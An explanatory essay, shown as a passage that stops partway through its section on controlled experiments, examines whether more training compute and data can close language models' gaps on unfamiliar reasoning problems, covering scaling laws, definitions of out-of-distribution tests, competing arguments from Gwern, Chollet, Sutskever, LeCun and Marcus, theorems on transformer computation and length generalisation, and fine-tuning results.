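# Whether more training compute and data can close AI capability gaps on unfamiliar reasoning problems

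## What scaling, unfamiliar problems and capability gaps mean

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text, and people use it to answer questions, write programs and work through problems in mathematics and science. These models are more reliable on problems that resemble something in their training data. Developers have improved them largely by scaling, which means building larger models and training them on more data with more computing power. Researchers disagree about whether further scaling will remove the weakness on unfamiliar problems. Some of the disagreement is about the evidence, and some arises because researchers use "scale", "unfamiliar" and "gap" to mean different things.

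### Training compute and training data

Developers train a model in two broad stages. In pretraining, the model processes a huge body of text, split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and predicts each token from the ones before it. After each batch of predictions, the training procedure slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce its errors. A model that has only been pretrained is called a base model.

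Post-training is all the training after pretraining. It usually begins with fine-tuning on worked examples and continues with reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts problems and the training procedure rewards successful attempts. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes this sequence as the standard pipeline for large language models.

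A finished model also uses computing power each time it answers, called test-time compute. It may use this to write out a long chain of thought (the intermediate steps before its answer), make repeated attempts, or adapt to the task while working on it. Its test score can therefore rise without any change in its training if the tester allows it ten times as many steps. The score can also rise because of the harness, the software around the model that controls what information it receives and retains during the test and what tools it can use.

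Pretraining and post-training both count as training compute, and the texts, worked examples and RL problems used in them all count as training data. Test-time compute counts as neither. In RL, the model generates attempts by the same operation it uses to answer a user, but this counts as training because the results change the parameters. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which set out how companies should count compute under the EU's AI Act, make much the same distinction. For the most capable models, they include the compute used to generate private synthetic training data, even samples the developer discards, and exclude evaluations. They also exclude the training of a "parent" model whose outputs a newer model learns to copy, so the compute counted for a small model can be less than the total used to develop it.

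For pretraining there is a simple estimate, which goes back to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020):

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 comes from counting arithmetic operations. To make a prediction, the model performs about two operations per parameter for each token, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many, which adds four more. For example, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) describes Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The rule gives 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (1.4 × 10¹²), or about 5.9 × 10²³ operations, which is within about 2% of the planned budget of 5.76 × 10²³.

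Many newer models are "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only some of their parameters for any one token, so for them the rule should use only the active parameters. RL also takes more compute per token. Shen and colleagues count 8 to 10 operations per parameter instead of 6, because the model first has to generate the text it then trains on.

Published figures often cover different stages as well. The technical report for a small model, *Limite 1B* (2026), counts pretraining and fine-tuning but leaves out RL, and compares the total with other models' figures, which cover different stages. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, relate a model's score after post-training to its pretraining compute alone. This suits their purpose of finding out what a given pretraining budget can lead to, but two models with the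 same compute figure may have had very different amounts of training.

### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a fitted curve, usually a power law, that relates a model's error to its size, its data or its training compute. For base models the error is usually the pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, which is the average error in predicting the next token of held-out text. Lower is better. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted this curve:

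L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The other letters are fitted constants. A/N^α is the part of the loss due to the model's limited size, and it shrinks as N grows. B/D^β is the part due to limited training, and it shrinks as D grows. E is the irreducible term, which remains however large the model and the data become. Hoffmann and colleagues interpret it as the entropy of natural text. People can continue a sentence in many ways, and no model can predict with certainty which one a writer chose.

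Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found errors in the original fit and corrected it. With their constants, rounded, the formula is

L = 1.817 + 482/N^0.348 + 2085/D^0.366

For a model of Chinchilla's size and data this gives a loss of about 1.97, which amounts to choosing among roughly seven equally likely tokens at every step. Only 0.16 of the 1.97 lies above the irreducible term. Now give the model ten times the parameters and ten times the tokens, which takes 100 times the compute. The loss falls to about 1.89. That is a drop of little more than 4% in the total, yet it removes more than half of what scaling could ever remove. (The step also goes far beyond the runs behind the fit, the largest of which had about 16 billion parameters.)

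*Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (2025) uses a simpler form of the curve, L₀ + a·C^(−b), in which compute C is the only variable. L₀ is again the irreducible term, and b sets how fast the rest of the loss shrinks as compute grows.

These curves describe how well a model predicts new text of the kind it trained on. Hoffmann and colleagues could fit theirs to the training loss because no run used up its body of text, so each batch tested the model on unseen text from the same source. The formula doesn't cover unfamiliar problems. Researchers can fit the same sort of curve to errors on those problems, but the irreducible term and the rate of improvement may both differ.

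### Familiar and unfamiliar problems

A test is in-distribution when it has the same kinds of problems as the training data, in the same proportions. Researchers usually make one by shuffling a collection of problems, training a model on most of them and testing it on the rest. A test is out-of-distribution (OOD) when it differs from the training data in a stated way. Whether a problem is OOD therefore depends on what the particular model was trained on.

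Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022), in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, put this in terms of probabilities. A dataset has a distribution of inputs, p(x), and for each input a distribution of correct outputs, p(y|x). If both are the same in training and test, the test is in-distribution. If either differs, the test is out-of-distribution (OOD).

For reasoning problems it helps to separate four kinds of shift:

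- *Changed surface details.* The training data have Ana buying 3 bags of 12 apples, and the test has Tomasz packing 7 crates of 15 lamps. The names, objects and numbers are new, but the solution is still one multiplication.
- *New combinations.* In training, the model sees lists to reverse and then sort, and lists to double and then add up. The test asks it to reverse a list and then double every number. It has met both operations, but never together. Success on such problems is compositional generalisation.
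- *Greater length.* The model trains on sums of numbers with up to five digits, and the test uses twenty digits. The procedure is the same and has to run for more steps. Success here is length generalisation.
- *A new kind of task.* The model has trained on arithmetic and on chess, and the test is a game that comes without instructions, so that the player has to find out the rules by trying moves.

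The boundaries are not sharp, and one test can mix several of these. A twenty-digit sum, for example, tests length but also contains numbers that the model has never seen. Still, current research draws similar distinctions. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026), for example, treats greater length, changed inputs that call for the same skill, and tasks that call for unseen skills as separate tests. In Hupkes and colleagues' terms, changes to surface details, combinations and length affect which questions appear but not the rule that links question to answer, while a new kind of task can also change the rule.

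Memorisation also helps a model more with some kinds of shift than with others. Memorisation means storing information about particular training examples rather than about the process that generated them. A model that has stored only the answer "36" for Ana's apples fails once the numbers change. A model that has stored a template for "bags of things" also gets Tomasz's lamps right, and may appear to understand multiplication until a problem needs two templates at once. So success on problems with changed surface details is weak evidence that a model can handle the other kinds of shift.

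To establish that a test is OOD, a researcher has to know what the model trained on, and for most large models nobody outside the company does. In *What Carries Forward?*, Ul Islam and Zaman (2026) checked the official documentation of 41 model releases with published weights against a list of disclosure requirements. Developers had adequately reported the amount of pretraining data for 37 of the releases, but the mix of subject areas for only three. None met the requirement on overlap between the training data and the tests, although some developers had reported overlap for selected tests.

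This makes it hard to rule out contamination, the presence of test items or close relatives of them in the training data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that a model can look robust only because a benchmark resembles its pretraining data. Hupkes and colleagues use the term "assumed shift" for studies that take their test to be OOD without checking, often because the researchers had no access to the training data. Not knowing the training data weakens claims of success more than claims of failure, because contamination can explain why a model solved a supposedly new problem but is a poor explanation for why it failed one. A failure may still have other causes, such as a bad harness or too little test-time compute.

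Researchers have two main ways to test a model on unfamiliar problems, and neither is fully satisfactory. They can write new problems after the model's training has ended, or keep a test private. This keeps exact copies out of the training data, but a new problem may be an old one with the names changed. Or they can train a model themselves on data that they control. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) does this with synthetic stories that should contain no misspellings, and then puts typos into the test stories. This makes it about as certain as possible that the test differs from the training data, but the results come from a toy model.

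### Three readings of "closing the gap"

The generalisation gap is the difference between a model's in-distribution and out-of-distribution (OOD) performance. (Textbooks often use the same phrase for a different quantity, the difference between error on the training examples and error on fresh ones.) When someone predicts that scaling will close this gap, they may mean that OOD error will reach some target, that the gap in percentage points will shrink, or that the ratio of the two errors will shrink. Even in a very simple case, some of these can happen without the others.

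Suppose a model gets 10% of in-distribution problems and 40% of OOD problems wrong, so the gap is 30 percentage points and the ratio is 4. Developers train a new version with 100 times the compute. The table shows the results if both errors halve with every tenfold increase in compute, and if OOD error instead halves only with every hundredfold increase.

| | In-distribution error | OOD error | Gap in points | Ratio of errors |
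|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10% | 40% | 30 | 4 |
| 100 times the compute, both errors halve per tenfold increase | 2.5% | 10% | 7.5 | 4 |
| 100 times the compute, OOD error halves per hundredfold increase | 2.5% | 20% | 17.5 | 8 |

If both errors halve at the same rate, the new model does as well on unfamiliar problems as the old one did on familiar ones. That meets a target of 10% error and shrinks the gap in points by three quarters, but the model is still four times as likely to fail on an unfamiliar problem as on a familiar one. With the slower rate, error on unfamiliar problems halves and the gap in points narrows, but the ratio between the two errors doubles. It is then equally fair to say that the model has improved on unfamiliar problems and that it has fallen further behind on them.

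The gap in points is the easiest of the three to misread. When both errors approach zero, the difference between them must too, whatever the model has learned. A very weak model can also have a small gap. If it fails on 95% of familiar problems and 99% of unfamiliar ones, the gap is only 4 points. OOD error alone doesn't show whether a model copes with unfamiliarity as such, because models that do better in-distribution often do better OOD as well. *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (2022) compares the two scores for this reason. But someone who has a particular problem to solve needs the OOD error and has little use for the ratio.

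The example so far assumes that both errors can fall to zero, but some of the error may be irreducible. Suppose scaling cannot remove 15 of the 40 points of OOD error, and the other 25 halve with every tenfold increase in compute. After a tenfold increase, this model's OOD error is 27.5%, against 28.3% for the earlier model, whose OOD error halves with every hundredfold increase. After a hundredfold increase, the errors are 21.3% and 20%, and the noise in a real test would hide the difference between the two curves. After a ten-thousandfold increase, they are 16.6% and 10%. With more compute, the earlier model's error keeps falling, while the other's never drops below 15%. Whether a given target can be met, and with how much compute, therefore depends on a part of the curve that present models may not have reached.

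People who expect scaling to close the gap think that enough varied data and compute push a model towards general methods, so its errors on unfamiliar problems keep falling too. Doubters think scaling mainly adds to what a model has memorised, and that it fails less often chiefly because fewer problems are unfamiliar to it.

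## Arguments and theorems on whether scale produces general methods

Optimists about scale usually think that once the training data are varied enough, a general method becomes the most efficient way to predict the next token, so ordinary training produces one without anyone having to design it into the model. Theorists have proved some results about what these models can compute, but none settles the dispute.

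### The compression argument

The best-known case for the optimists comes from the pseudonymous writer Gwern (2020), in *The Scaling Hypothesis*. OpenAI had just announced GPT-3, a language model more than 100 times the size of its predecessor. It could pick up simple tasks from a few examples in its input, although its developers had trained it only to predict text. To see why size and data might have this effect, it helps to think of prediction as compression. If a model gives probability p to the token that actually comes next, its loss on that token is −log₂ p bits, and with a suitable code that is also the space the token takes up in a compressed file. A fair comparison of two models has to count the space for the models as well:

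total cost = bits to describe the model + bits to encode the data with the model's help

Early in training, memorising is the quickest way to reduce errors. According to Gwern, the parts of a network that store pieces of the data or rely on superficial features learn fastest and are the easiest to represent. But memorising takes up more of the network's capacity with every new example, while a general algorithm needs the same amount however many examples it covers. With enough examples, the algorithm needs less capacity than memorising, and training should then switch to it, perhaps abruptly.

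Adding two numbers from 0 to 999 illustrates the sizes involved. There are a million such pairs, and their sums run from 0 to 1,998, so storing one answer takes log₂ 1,999, or about 11 bits, and storing all of them takes about 11 million bits. Suppose, for illustration, that a network needs 50,000 bits to represent the procedure of adding digit by digit and carrying. Memorising 1,000 different sums from the training data takes only 11,000 bits, so it needs less space than the algorithm. The two need equal space at 50,000 / 11, or about 4,500 sums, which is less than half a percent of all the pairs. At 100,000 sums, the table needs 22 times as much space as the algorithm. A model that has switched to the algorithm also correctly answers sums it has never seen.

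The conclusion holds even if the algorithm takes up much more space. Gwern guesses that a network could memorise tens of thousands of sums in the space the algorithm needs. The break-even point would then be tens of thousands of examples, still under a tenth of the pairs. For numbers of up to six digits, there are a trillion pairs and each answer takes about 21 bits, so storing a full table is impractical.

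The pressure towards a general method comes from the number of distinct examples, which may grow far more slowly than the number of tokens. Suppose the training text contains a million sums but only 1,000 distinct ones, because people mostly add round numbers and common prices. A table of those 1,000 answers takes 11,000 bits and predicts all million cases perfectly. The algorithm takes 50,000 bits, so the table is shorter, and more text of the same kind won't change that.

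The argument also requires training to find the solution with the lower total in the formula above, which is harder to defend. Developers don't minimise that total. They fix the number of parameters in advance and minimise only the prediction error, so training doesn't directly penalise a model for storing a table. Gwern replies that a memorising solution would become extremely large, and that a big network works like many smaller ones whose quirks average out, which favours simple solutions. But scaling also adds room for tables. If models store a few bits per parameter, as later experiments suggest, a model with a billion parameters could hold the complete addition table more than a hundred times over. A larger model is therefore under less pressure to find the algorithm for any one task, unless its data also becomes more varied.

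Training can fail to find even a very short program. Suppose a hidden rule picks 50 positions in a string of 100 zeros and ones and checks whether the number of ones there is odd. Writing down the rule takes 100 bits, one for each position, which is far fewer than any useful table would take, so compression picks out the right solution. But any wrong guess, even one that has 49 of the 50 positions right and misses the last, predicts the answer no better than a coin toss. So training by small adjustments gets almost no information about which way to adjust, and theorists have proved that such methods, given a little noise, need an astronomical number of steps. Most subjects people write about are probably easier to learn, because the writing includes many simpler versions of the same skills.

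Gwern extends the argument from arithmetic to language as a whole. A model that guesses characters at random needs 8 bits for each one. Learning how often letters and spaces occur brings this down to about 5, and learning words and punctuation to 3 or 4. At about 2 bits, the model's sentences start to make sense. After that, the gains are tiny and require harder skills. For example, always choosing "she" for a woman called Janelle, instead of guessing between "he" and "she", saves less than 0.02 bits per character. Gwern estimates that people get to about 0.7 bits, and that models at the time were more than 0.4 bits worse. He argues that to close this gap and predict every passage as well as a person, a model would need a grasp of causality, common sense and whatever else a reader needs for the hardest passages.

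A model's average loss can't establish that it meets the essay's condition of doing as well as a person on every string. Chinchilla's loss of 1.97 nats per token equals about 2.8 bits per token, or roughly 0.7 bits per character if a token has four characters. The figure for people is also about 0.7, though it was measured on different texts, so the comparison is loose. Yet Chinchilla, released in 2022, didn't reason as well as people do. A model can offset bad predictions where reasoning is needed with very good ones on names, dates and set phrases, because it has stored more of these than any person could.

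Gwern acknowledges several ways this could have failed. There might not have been enough text for subtle patterns to stand out from the noise. Models might have needed to be unimaginably larger, or to have a different architecture for abstraction. Or training might have kept adding facts and surface patterns without ever producing reasoning, which is close to what sceptics believe is happening. In response, Gwern cites video games in which a program generates the levels. Agents trained on hundreds of levels learned each one separately and got worse at others, while agents trained on thousands began to solve levels they had never seen, as the argument predicts. But the same program generates the training levels and the new ones, so the test is in-distribution and doesn't show whether the skill would carry over to a different game.

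The optimists' position has changed little since. According to Infobae's *"La gran mentira" de la IA* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, returned in February 2026 to his 2017 hypothesis that clever new methods matter little compared with computing power, data and the amount of training.

### The coverage argument

The clearest version of the opposite view comes from François Chollet, who devised the ARC puzzles, in which the solver has to work out a new rule from a few examples. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he described a large language model as a "big interpolative memory", meaning that it fills in the space between known points. A model that has seen many problems about bags of apples and crates of lamps can handle boxes of pencils, because the new problem lies between old ones. In a comment that the programmer Simon Willison quotes, Chollet grants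 that this is tremendously useful for automating a known task that matches the training data, but it stops working when a problem requires adapting to something new.

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its built-in knowledge, the amount of experience it has had, and how much the new tasks differ from that experience. Suppose two programs start with the same built-in knowledge and end up playing a board game equally well, but one needed ten million practice games and the other needed a hundred. By this definition the second is far more intelligent, although a match between them wouldn't reveal it. Chollet compares skill to driving on existing roads and intelligence to building new ones, according to The Decoder's *Francois Chollet on the end of scaling*.

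Scaling can then raise test scores without making a model more intelligent. Suppose 70% of the problems in a test resemble something in the training data, and a model solves 95% of these but only 5% of the rest, for a score of 68%. If its developers add data until 90% of the test problems resemble something in training, the score rises to 86%, but the model still fails 95% of the unfamiliar problems. Anyone who saw only the two scores might well conclude that the model had learned to reason better.

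A weakness of the argument is that "interpolation" can be stretched to fit almost any success. If a model solves a problem, a sceptic can always say that something similar must have been in the training data. A memory that stores procedures and combines them freely also begins to resemble a general method. The claim that a model is interpolating can be tested only if researchers specify in advance how the test differs from the training data, then check whether success falls as that difference grows.

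Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and later Safe Superintelligence, said in a November 2025 interview with Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He asked listeners to imagine two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career. Sutskever said models are like a more extreme version of the first student, because developers collect every competition problem they can find and then generate more. He added that a fifteen-year-old has seen a tiny fraction as much data as a model and knows much less, but knows it more deeply.

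Evolution may account for some of this. Sutskever accepts that it could have equipped people for seeing and moving, which mattered to their ancestors for millions of years. He doesn't think it explains why people learn mathematics and programming from so little data, since those skills are too recent. Patel interpreted the two students differently, suggesting that pretraining may already provide the 10,000 hours, without much generalisation. Sutskever answered that it is very hard to tell how a model relies on its pretraining data.

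After many people took the interview as an announcement that scaling was over, Sutskever soon clarified that current methods will keep bringing improvements and won't stall, but that something important will still be missing, according to a 28 November 2025 update to The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025). The clarified claim is compatible with falling error on unfamiliar problems. It also concerns how much data a model needs, which is separate from the generalisation gap. A model could need a thousand times as much practice as a person and still handle new problems well after that practice.

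### Sceptics after the mathematical results of 2026

Yann LeCun, who won a Turing Award for his work on neural networks and now leads a company that builds another kind of AI, used to make a very strong version of the coverage argument. Xataka's *El gran baño de realidad de Yann LeCun* quotes him as saying that a language model is a system with gigantic memory and retrieval, and not one that invents new solutions. This is hard to reconcile with the AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, because nobody had written down a proof for the model to retrieve. A defender can still say that the model combined known techniques, but much of what people call reasoning is combining known techniques.

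LeCun now places the weakness of language models mainly outside mathematics. In July 2026 he said that they handle sequences of symbols well but won't lead to real intelligence (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). In October he allowed that they excel at programming and mathematics, where sequences are predictable, but said that most information about the physical world is much less so (IT之家, 2026, *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界*). After the Riemann proof he asked why there were still no fully self-driving cars, given that a seventeen-year-old learns to drive in about 20 hours and companies have billions of hours of data. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) also includes a reader's obvious reply that the seventeen-year-old has had seventeen years of training. Driving is an awkward test of reasoning because so much of it is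 perception and control.

LeCun also has research that supports his argument. Cadot (2026), in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM*, describes a study that LeCun and Randall Balestriero put online on 29 October 2026, in which they argue that a small model with the right data forms a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times its size. If they are right, this is evidence against simply adding parameters, but weaker evidence against the compression argument, which always depended on what the data contain.

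Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of neural networks, has likewise accepted the results but kept his conclusion. When OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical results in October, Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, complained that the company had disclosed neither the method nor the failure rate, leaving outsiders with "zero idea of how generalizable the result is outside math". He wrote that the system might be a step towards general intelligence, or a clever use of proof checking and synthetic data in a field where computers can verify answers. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, called the November proof "truly, genuinely amazing" and stressed that an exceptional mathematician had guided the model over several months. His doubt about other fields is reasonable, and experiments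 can test it. His point about guidance is weaker, because a model that needs help to prove the Riemann hypothesis may need none on problems that are merely unfamiliar.

### Scale combined with other methods

An intermediate view is that scale works, but only together with new training methods or adaptation during the test. Chollet holds a version of this view. In *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence* (2025), he maintained that large-scale pretraining had "plateaued on true generalization", but he has never thought machines incapable of such generalization. He sees test-time adaptation and the recombination of known parts as the way forward, according to *François Chollet* (2025), getAbstract's summary of one of his talks.

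A system given a puzzle with three worked examples can make variations of the examples, briefly train a copy of the model on them, and then answer. Or it can write hundreds of short programs, run each on the three examples, and keep those that give the right results. In both cases, pretraining supplies the parts, and the system combines them after it has seen the puzzle. Scale still matters, because a model with more parts and better guesses has to search less. But the same model might fail if it had to answer immediately, in which case its score depends heavily on test-time compute.

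Marcus instead distinguishes neural networks from conventional software. According to Infobae, he told an interviewer in November 2026 that AI companies had been surrounding their models with ordinary programming since late 2023 while letting the public believe that they were only making the models larger. Infobae cites an estimate that 98.4% of the code of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, is infrastructure around a simple loop in which the model outputs a request and the program carries it out. The share of code reflects how much engineering goes into the harness around a model, but not how much the harness contributes to the system's ability, since lines of code and billions of trained parameters aren't comparable. Measuring that contribution would require running the same model with and without the harness.

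Sutskever hopes for progress from better training methods. In RL, a model may take thousands of steps before anyone grades the result, and it learns nothing until then. People can sense how they are doing along the way, and he thinks a good equivalent for models, called a value function, would make RL more efficient. He also told Patel that developers can achieve the same results without a value function, only more slowly. A value function would therefore save compute, but the deeper fix for poor generalisation would have to be something else, which he declined to describe.

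### What transformers can compute

No amount of training can produce a general method that a network is unable to represent. Nearly all large language models are transformers, which pass each token through a fixed number of layers. Each layer can use all the earlier tokens at once, which suits work that can be done in parallel. But when each step of a problem depends on the one before, the model has only that fixed number of layers to work through the steps, however long the problem is.

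William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that a transformer of fixed depth can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰ in one pass, provided that the precision of its stored numbers grows only slowly with input length. TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve when each gate checks whether enough of its inputs are on and the number of gates grows no faster than some power of the input length. Adding and multiplying two numbers are both in TC⁰, so the theorem does not rule out a transformer learning to do either.

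Keeping track of five cups is probably harder. The cups stand in a row with a different coin under each, and the task is to say where each coin ends up after a long list of swaps. David Barrington showed in the 1980s that problems like this are as hard as any in NC¹, a class that contains TC⁰. If TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, as theorists have long believed, then no transformer of fixed depth can answer in one pass for lists of every length, and neither training on more lists nor widening the network would change that.

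Extra layers help a great deal, though, because a network can combine neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. This takes about ten rounds for 1,000 swaps and about twenty for a million. The theorem concerns lists that grow without limit, whereas a model with a hundred layers may have enough depth for any list it is given in practice. If such a model fails on thirty swaps, the more likely reason is that training never produced the pairing procedure.

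A chain of thought removes the one-pass limit, because every token the model writes becomes input for the next pass. The model can write down the order of the coins after each swap, so each pass handles only one swap. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that transformers allowed a number of steps polynomial in the input length can solve exactly the problems in P, the class that ordinary computers solve in polynomial time. The chain has to grow with the problem, and a handful of steps adds little. The one-pass limit therefore isn't a reason to expect failure from models that reason at length before answering.

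These theorems all concern what a model can do with some setting of its parameters, but training may never find that setting. Written steps can help with this too. In the example of the hidden positions, suppose the training data show whether the running count is odd or even after each position. The model can then learn separately whether each position matters. This makes a practically impossible learning problem easy, so the form of the data can matter more than the amount.

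### What theorists have proved about length generalisation

No theorem can guarantee success on problems longer than those in training without some assumption about the rule the learner acquires. For example, a rule that adds correctly up to twenty digits and outputs zero for anything longer fits every training set of twenty-digit sums. To exclude such rules, theorists usually assume that the learner picks the simplest rule that fits the data, much as in the compression argument.

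Some exact results hold under that assumption. A finite-state machine is a device with a fixed number of internal states that reads its input one symbol at a time. If two such machines have at most n states each and agree on all inputs up to length 2n − 2, they agree on all inputs of any length. So a learner that has seen all inputs up to that length, and picks the smallest machine that fits them, will be correct on inputs of any length. Telling whether a string has an odd number of ones takes two states, so strings of up to two symbols are enough. The cups have 120 possible orders and so need 120 states, and the guarantee requires all lists of up to 238 swaps. With ten possible swaps at each step, there are 10²³⁸ lists of exactly 238 swaps, in addition to all the shorter ones.

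The guarantee does not hold for richer kinds of rules, such as context-free grammars, which can describe brackets nested to any depth. No computable formula can give the length of training examples needed to distinguish any two such grammars that describe different languages. That formula would make it possible to decide whether any two context-free grammars describe the same language, and logicians have proved that no algorithm can do this.

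In 2024, Xinting Huang and colleagues proved that, for a certain family of rules, an idealised learner handles longer inputs correctly once its training examples are long enough. This learner always chooses a transformer that fits the data and scores low on a particular measure of complexity. The family includes copying a sequence in which no symbol repeats, but not checking for an odd number of ones. The result gives some reason to expect length generalisation on certain tasks and not on others, whatever the size of the model. But actual training at best approximates the idealised learner, so experiments are needed to test how accurate the prediction is.

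### How small errors add up

A model may have the right method and still fail on long problems because it makes occasional mistakes in applying it. If it gets each step right with probability p, and mistakes are independent, it completes n steps without a mistake with probability pⁿ. Raising its accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% raises its chance of completing 100 steps from 37% to 90%. The number of steps it has a 50% chance of completing rises from about 69 to about 693. On a test of single steps, the same improvement would be less than one percentage point and easy to miss.

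This supports Gwern's claim that the last small gains in prediction are the valuable ones. Gwern makes the same point about people, who differ little in everyday actions but can ruin their lives with one bad decision among millions. LeCun has instead used the formula to argue that errors doom any model that writes one token after another. The arithmetic is sound in both cases, but the outcome depends on how fast the error per step falls with scale and whether the model can detect and correct its mistakes, which the formula leaves out.

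The same arithmetic can make a generalisation gap appear to close. Suppose a model errs on 0.1% of familiar steps and 1% of unfamiliar ones. On problems of 100 steps, it succeeds 90% and 37% of the time, a gap of more than 50 points. If scaling cuts both error rates to a tenth, the success rates become 99% and 90%, and the gap shrinks to about 9 points, even though unfamiliar steps still go wrong ten times as often. The model needn't have learned any new method to improve this much. And if an unfamiliar problem requires something the model can't do at all, its errors are no longer independent, because it fails at the same step every time, however reliable it is at the others.

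### Skills learned in order of frequency

Loss falls smoothly as models grow, while particular abilities sometimes appear suddenly. Eric Michaud's quantization hypothesis accounts for both. Under this hypothesis, a network learns separate pieces, or quanta, such as the ability to continue a numbered list. A network either has a piece or doesn't, and it acquires them in order, starting with those that most often help with prediction. Each piece brings a sudden improvement, but there are so many that the average loss falls smoothly.

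The power law comes from assuming that the k-th most used skill comes up with a frequency proportional to 1/k^(α+1), where α is a positive constant. Once a network has learned the first n skills, the remaining reducible loss comes from the rarer ones, whose frequencies add up to a total proportional to 1/n^α. If each skill takes up about the same number of parameters, n grows in proportion to model size, and the reducible loss falls as a power of model size, as in the scaling laws.

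The data needed grows faster than the number of skills learned. If a network needs some minimum number of examples to learn a skill, a skill that is a hundred times rarer needs a hundred times as much text. With α = 1, the frequencies fall as 1/k², so learning ten times as many skills takes 100 times the data. More generally, the number of skills learned, n, grows as the data to the power 1/(α+1), and the reducible loss falls with an exponent of α/(α+1). This gives a testable relationship between the two exponents in a scaling law, but it fits only loosely. In Besiroglu and colleagues' corrected version of the Chinchilla curve, the exponent for model size is 0.348, which would imply about 0.26 for data, but the fitted value is 0.366.

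The picture still helps show why rare skills are a problem. Xataka cites LeCun's figure of about 30 trillion tokens for training a typical model, and an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that there are about 300 trillion tokens of good public text. If a skill takes 1,000 examples to learn, a model trained on 30 trillion tokens can learn any skill that comes up at least once in 30 billion tokens. Training on all 300 trillion would extend this to skills that come up once in 300 billion. A model can't learn a skill this way if nobody's writing calls for it, but developers can make a rare skill common by writing exercises for it or generating them with another model.

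New combinations of skills are the hardest case because they are the rarest in training data. If two skills each appear once in a million tokens, independently of each other, they appear together only once in a trillion. A model that had to learn every combination separately would never learn them all, but one that could combine skills it had learned individually would need no examples of the combination. Michaud's account doesn't predict which of these happens, because a quantum can be a narrow pattern or a general procedure.

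### What each position predicts

Proponents of all the positions expect scores to keep rising, so rising scores can't show which position is right. They disagree about what should happen when researchers control the training data and know exactly how the test differs from it.

| Experiment | Compression argument | Coverage argument | Scale plus other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train on more distinct examples of one task | Past some number of examples, error drops sharply on all cases, including distant ones | Error drops near the new examples and hardly at all far from them | Little change far from the examples, unless the training method changes too |
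| Enlarge the model but keep the same data | Limited gains, and possibly more memorising | Better recall and smoother interpolation | More parts to build with, but no better at combining them in one pass |
| Allow more steps or adaptation during the test | Helpful, but improvement in a single pass should continue too | Helpful only where training covered similar reasoning | Large gains on new combinations and new tasks |

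If the coverage argument is right, ability should also stay uneven as models grow. *What if LLMs are mostly crystallized intelligence* says that companies would then have to collect specialised data for one field after another, and that progress could slow when general text runs out. But the essay also notes that language models play the negotiation game Diplomacy well without special training and do well on ARC puzzles, which doesn't look much like narrow coverage.

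Michaud's account and the theorems lead to narrower predictions. A rare skill should appear late and fairly suddenly, and making it more common in the data should make it appear earlier. A model that answers in one pass should have trouble with long chains of dependent steps, and writing out the steps should help it more than extra width does. On tasks outside the family covered by Huang and colleagues' proof, even large models trained on short examples should often fail on long ones.

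## Experiments that train models on known data

Researchers who train a model themselves know which problems were in its training data, so they can verify that a test is out-of-distribution (OOD) instead of assuming it. They can also change one factor at a time, such as the number of training examples, their variety or the size of the model. Neither is possible with a commercial language model, whose training data are largely unknown.

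In some of these experiments, the model starts from random parameters and trains only on the researchers' data. In others, the researchers fine-tune a pretrained model on worked examples that they control. Fine-tuning lets them study larger and more capable models, but the test is out-of-distribution (OOD) only relative to the fine-tuning data, because pretraining may have covered something similar.

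Early results were mixed. *-CFQ* (2020) enlarged the training set for a task in which a model turns questions into formal queries. More data kept helping, but new combinations stayed hard at every training set size. In 2022, Qiu and colleagues varied the size of pretrained models on similar tasks. According to *A Survey on Compositional Generalization in Applications* (2023), larger models generally did no better on new combinations after fine-tuning, and sometimes did worse. Larger models did do better when they only received examples in the prompt, but smaller fine-tuned models still beat them.

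### More examples of the same tasks

Two experiments from 2026 increased the amount of fine-tuning data, and their results on the generalisation gap appear to conflict. In *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026) taught Qwen3-4B, an open 4-billion-parameter model, to apply chains of simple operations to strings of Greek letters. The five operations include reversing the string, doubling every letter, and swapping α with β and γ with δ. Given αγ and the instructions to double, reverse and swap, the model has to write ααγγ, then γγαα, then δδββ.

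All the training problems in this experiment had three steps, and the full set contained 1,666 of them. When trained on a tenth of the set, the model solved 91.9% of new three-step problems but only 58.7% of seven-step ones. When trained on the full set, it solved 99.3% and 88.9%, so the gap shrank from 33 percentage points to about 10.

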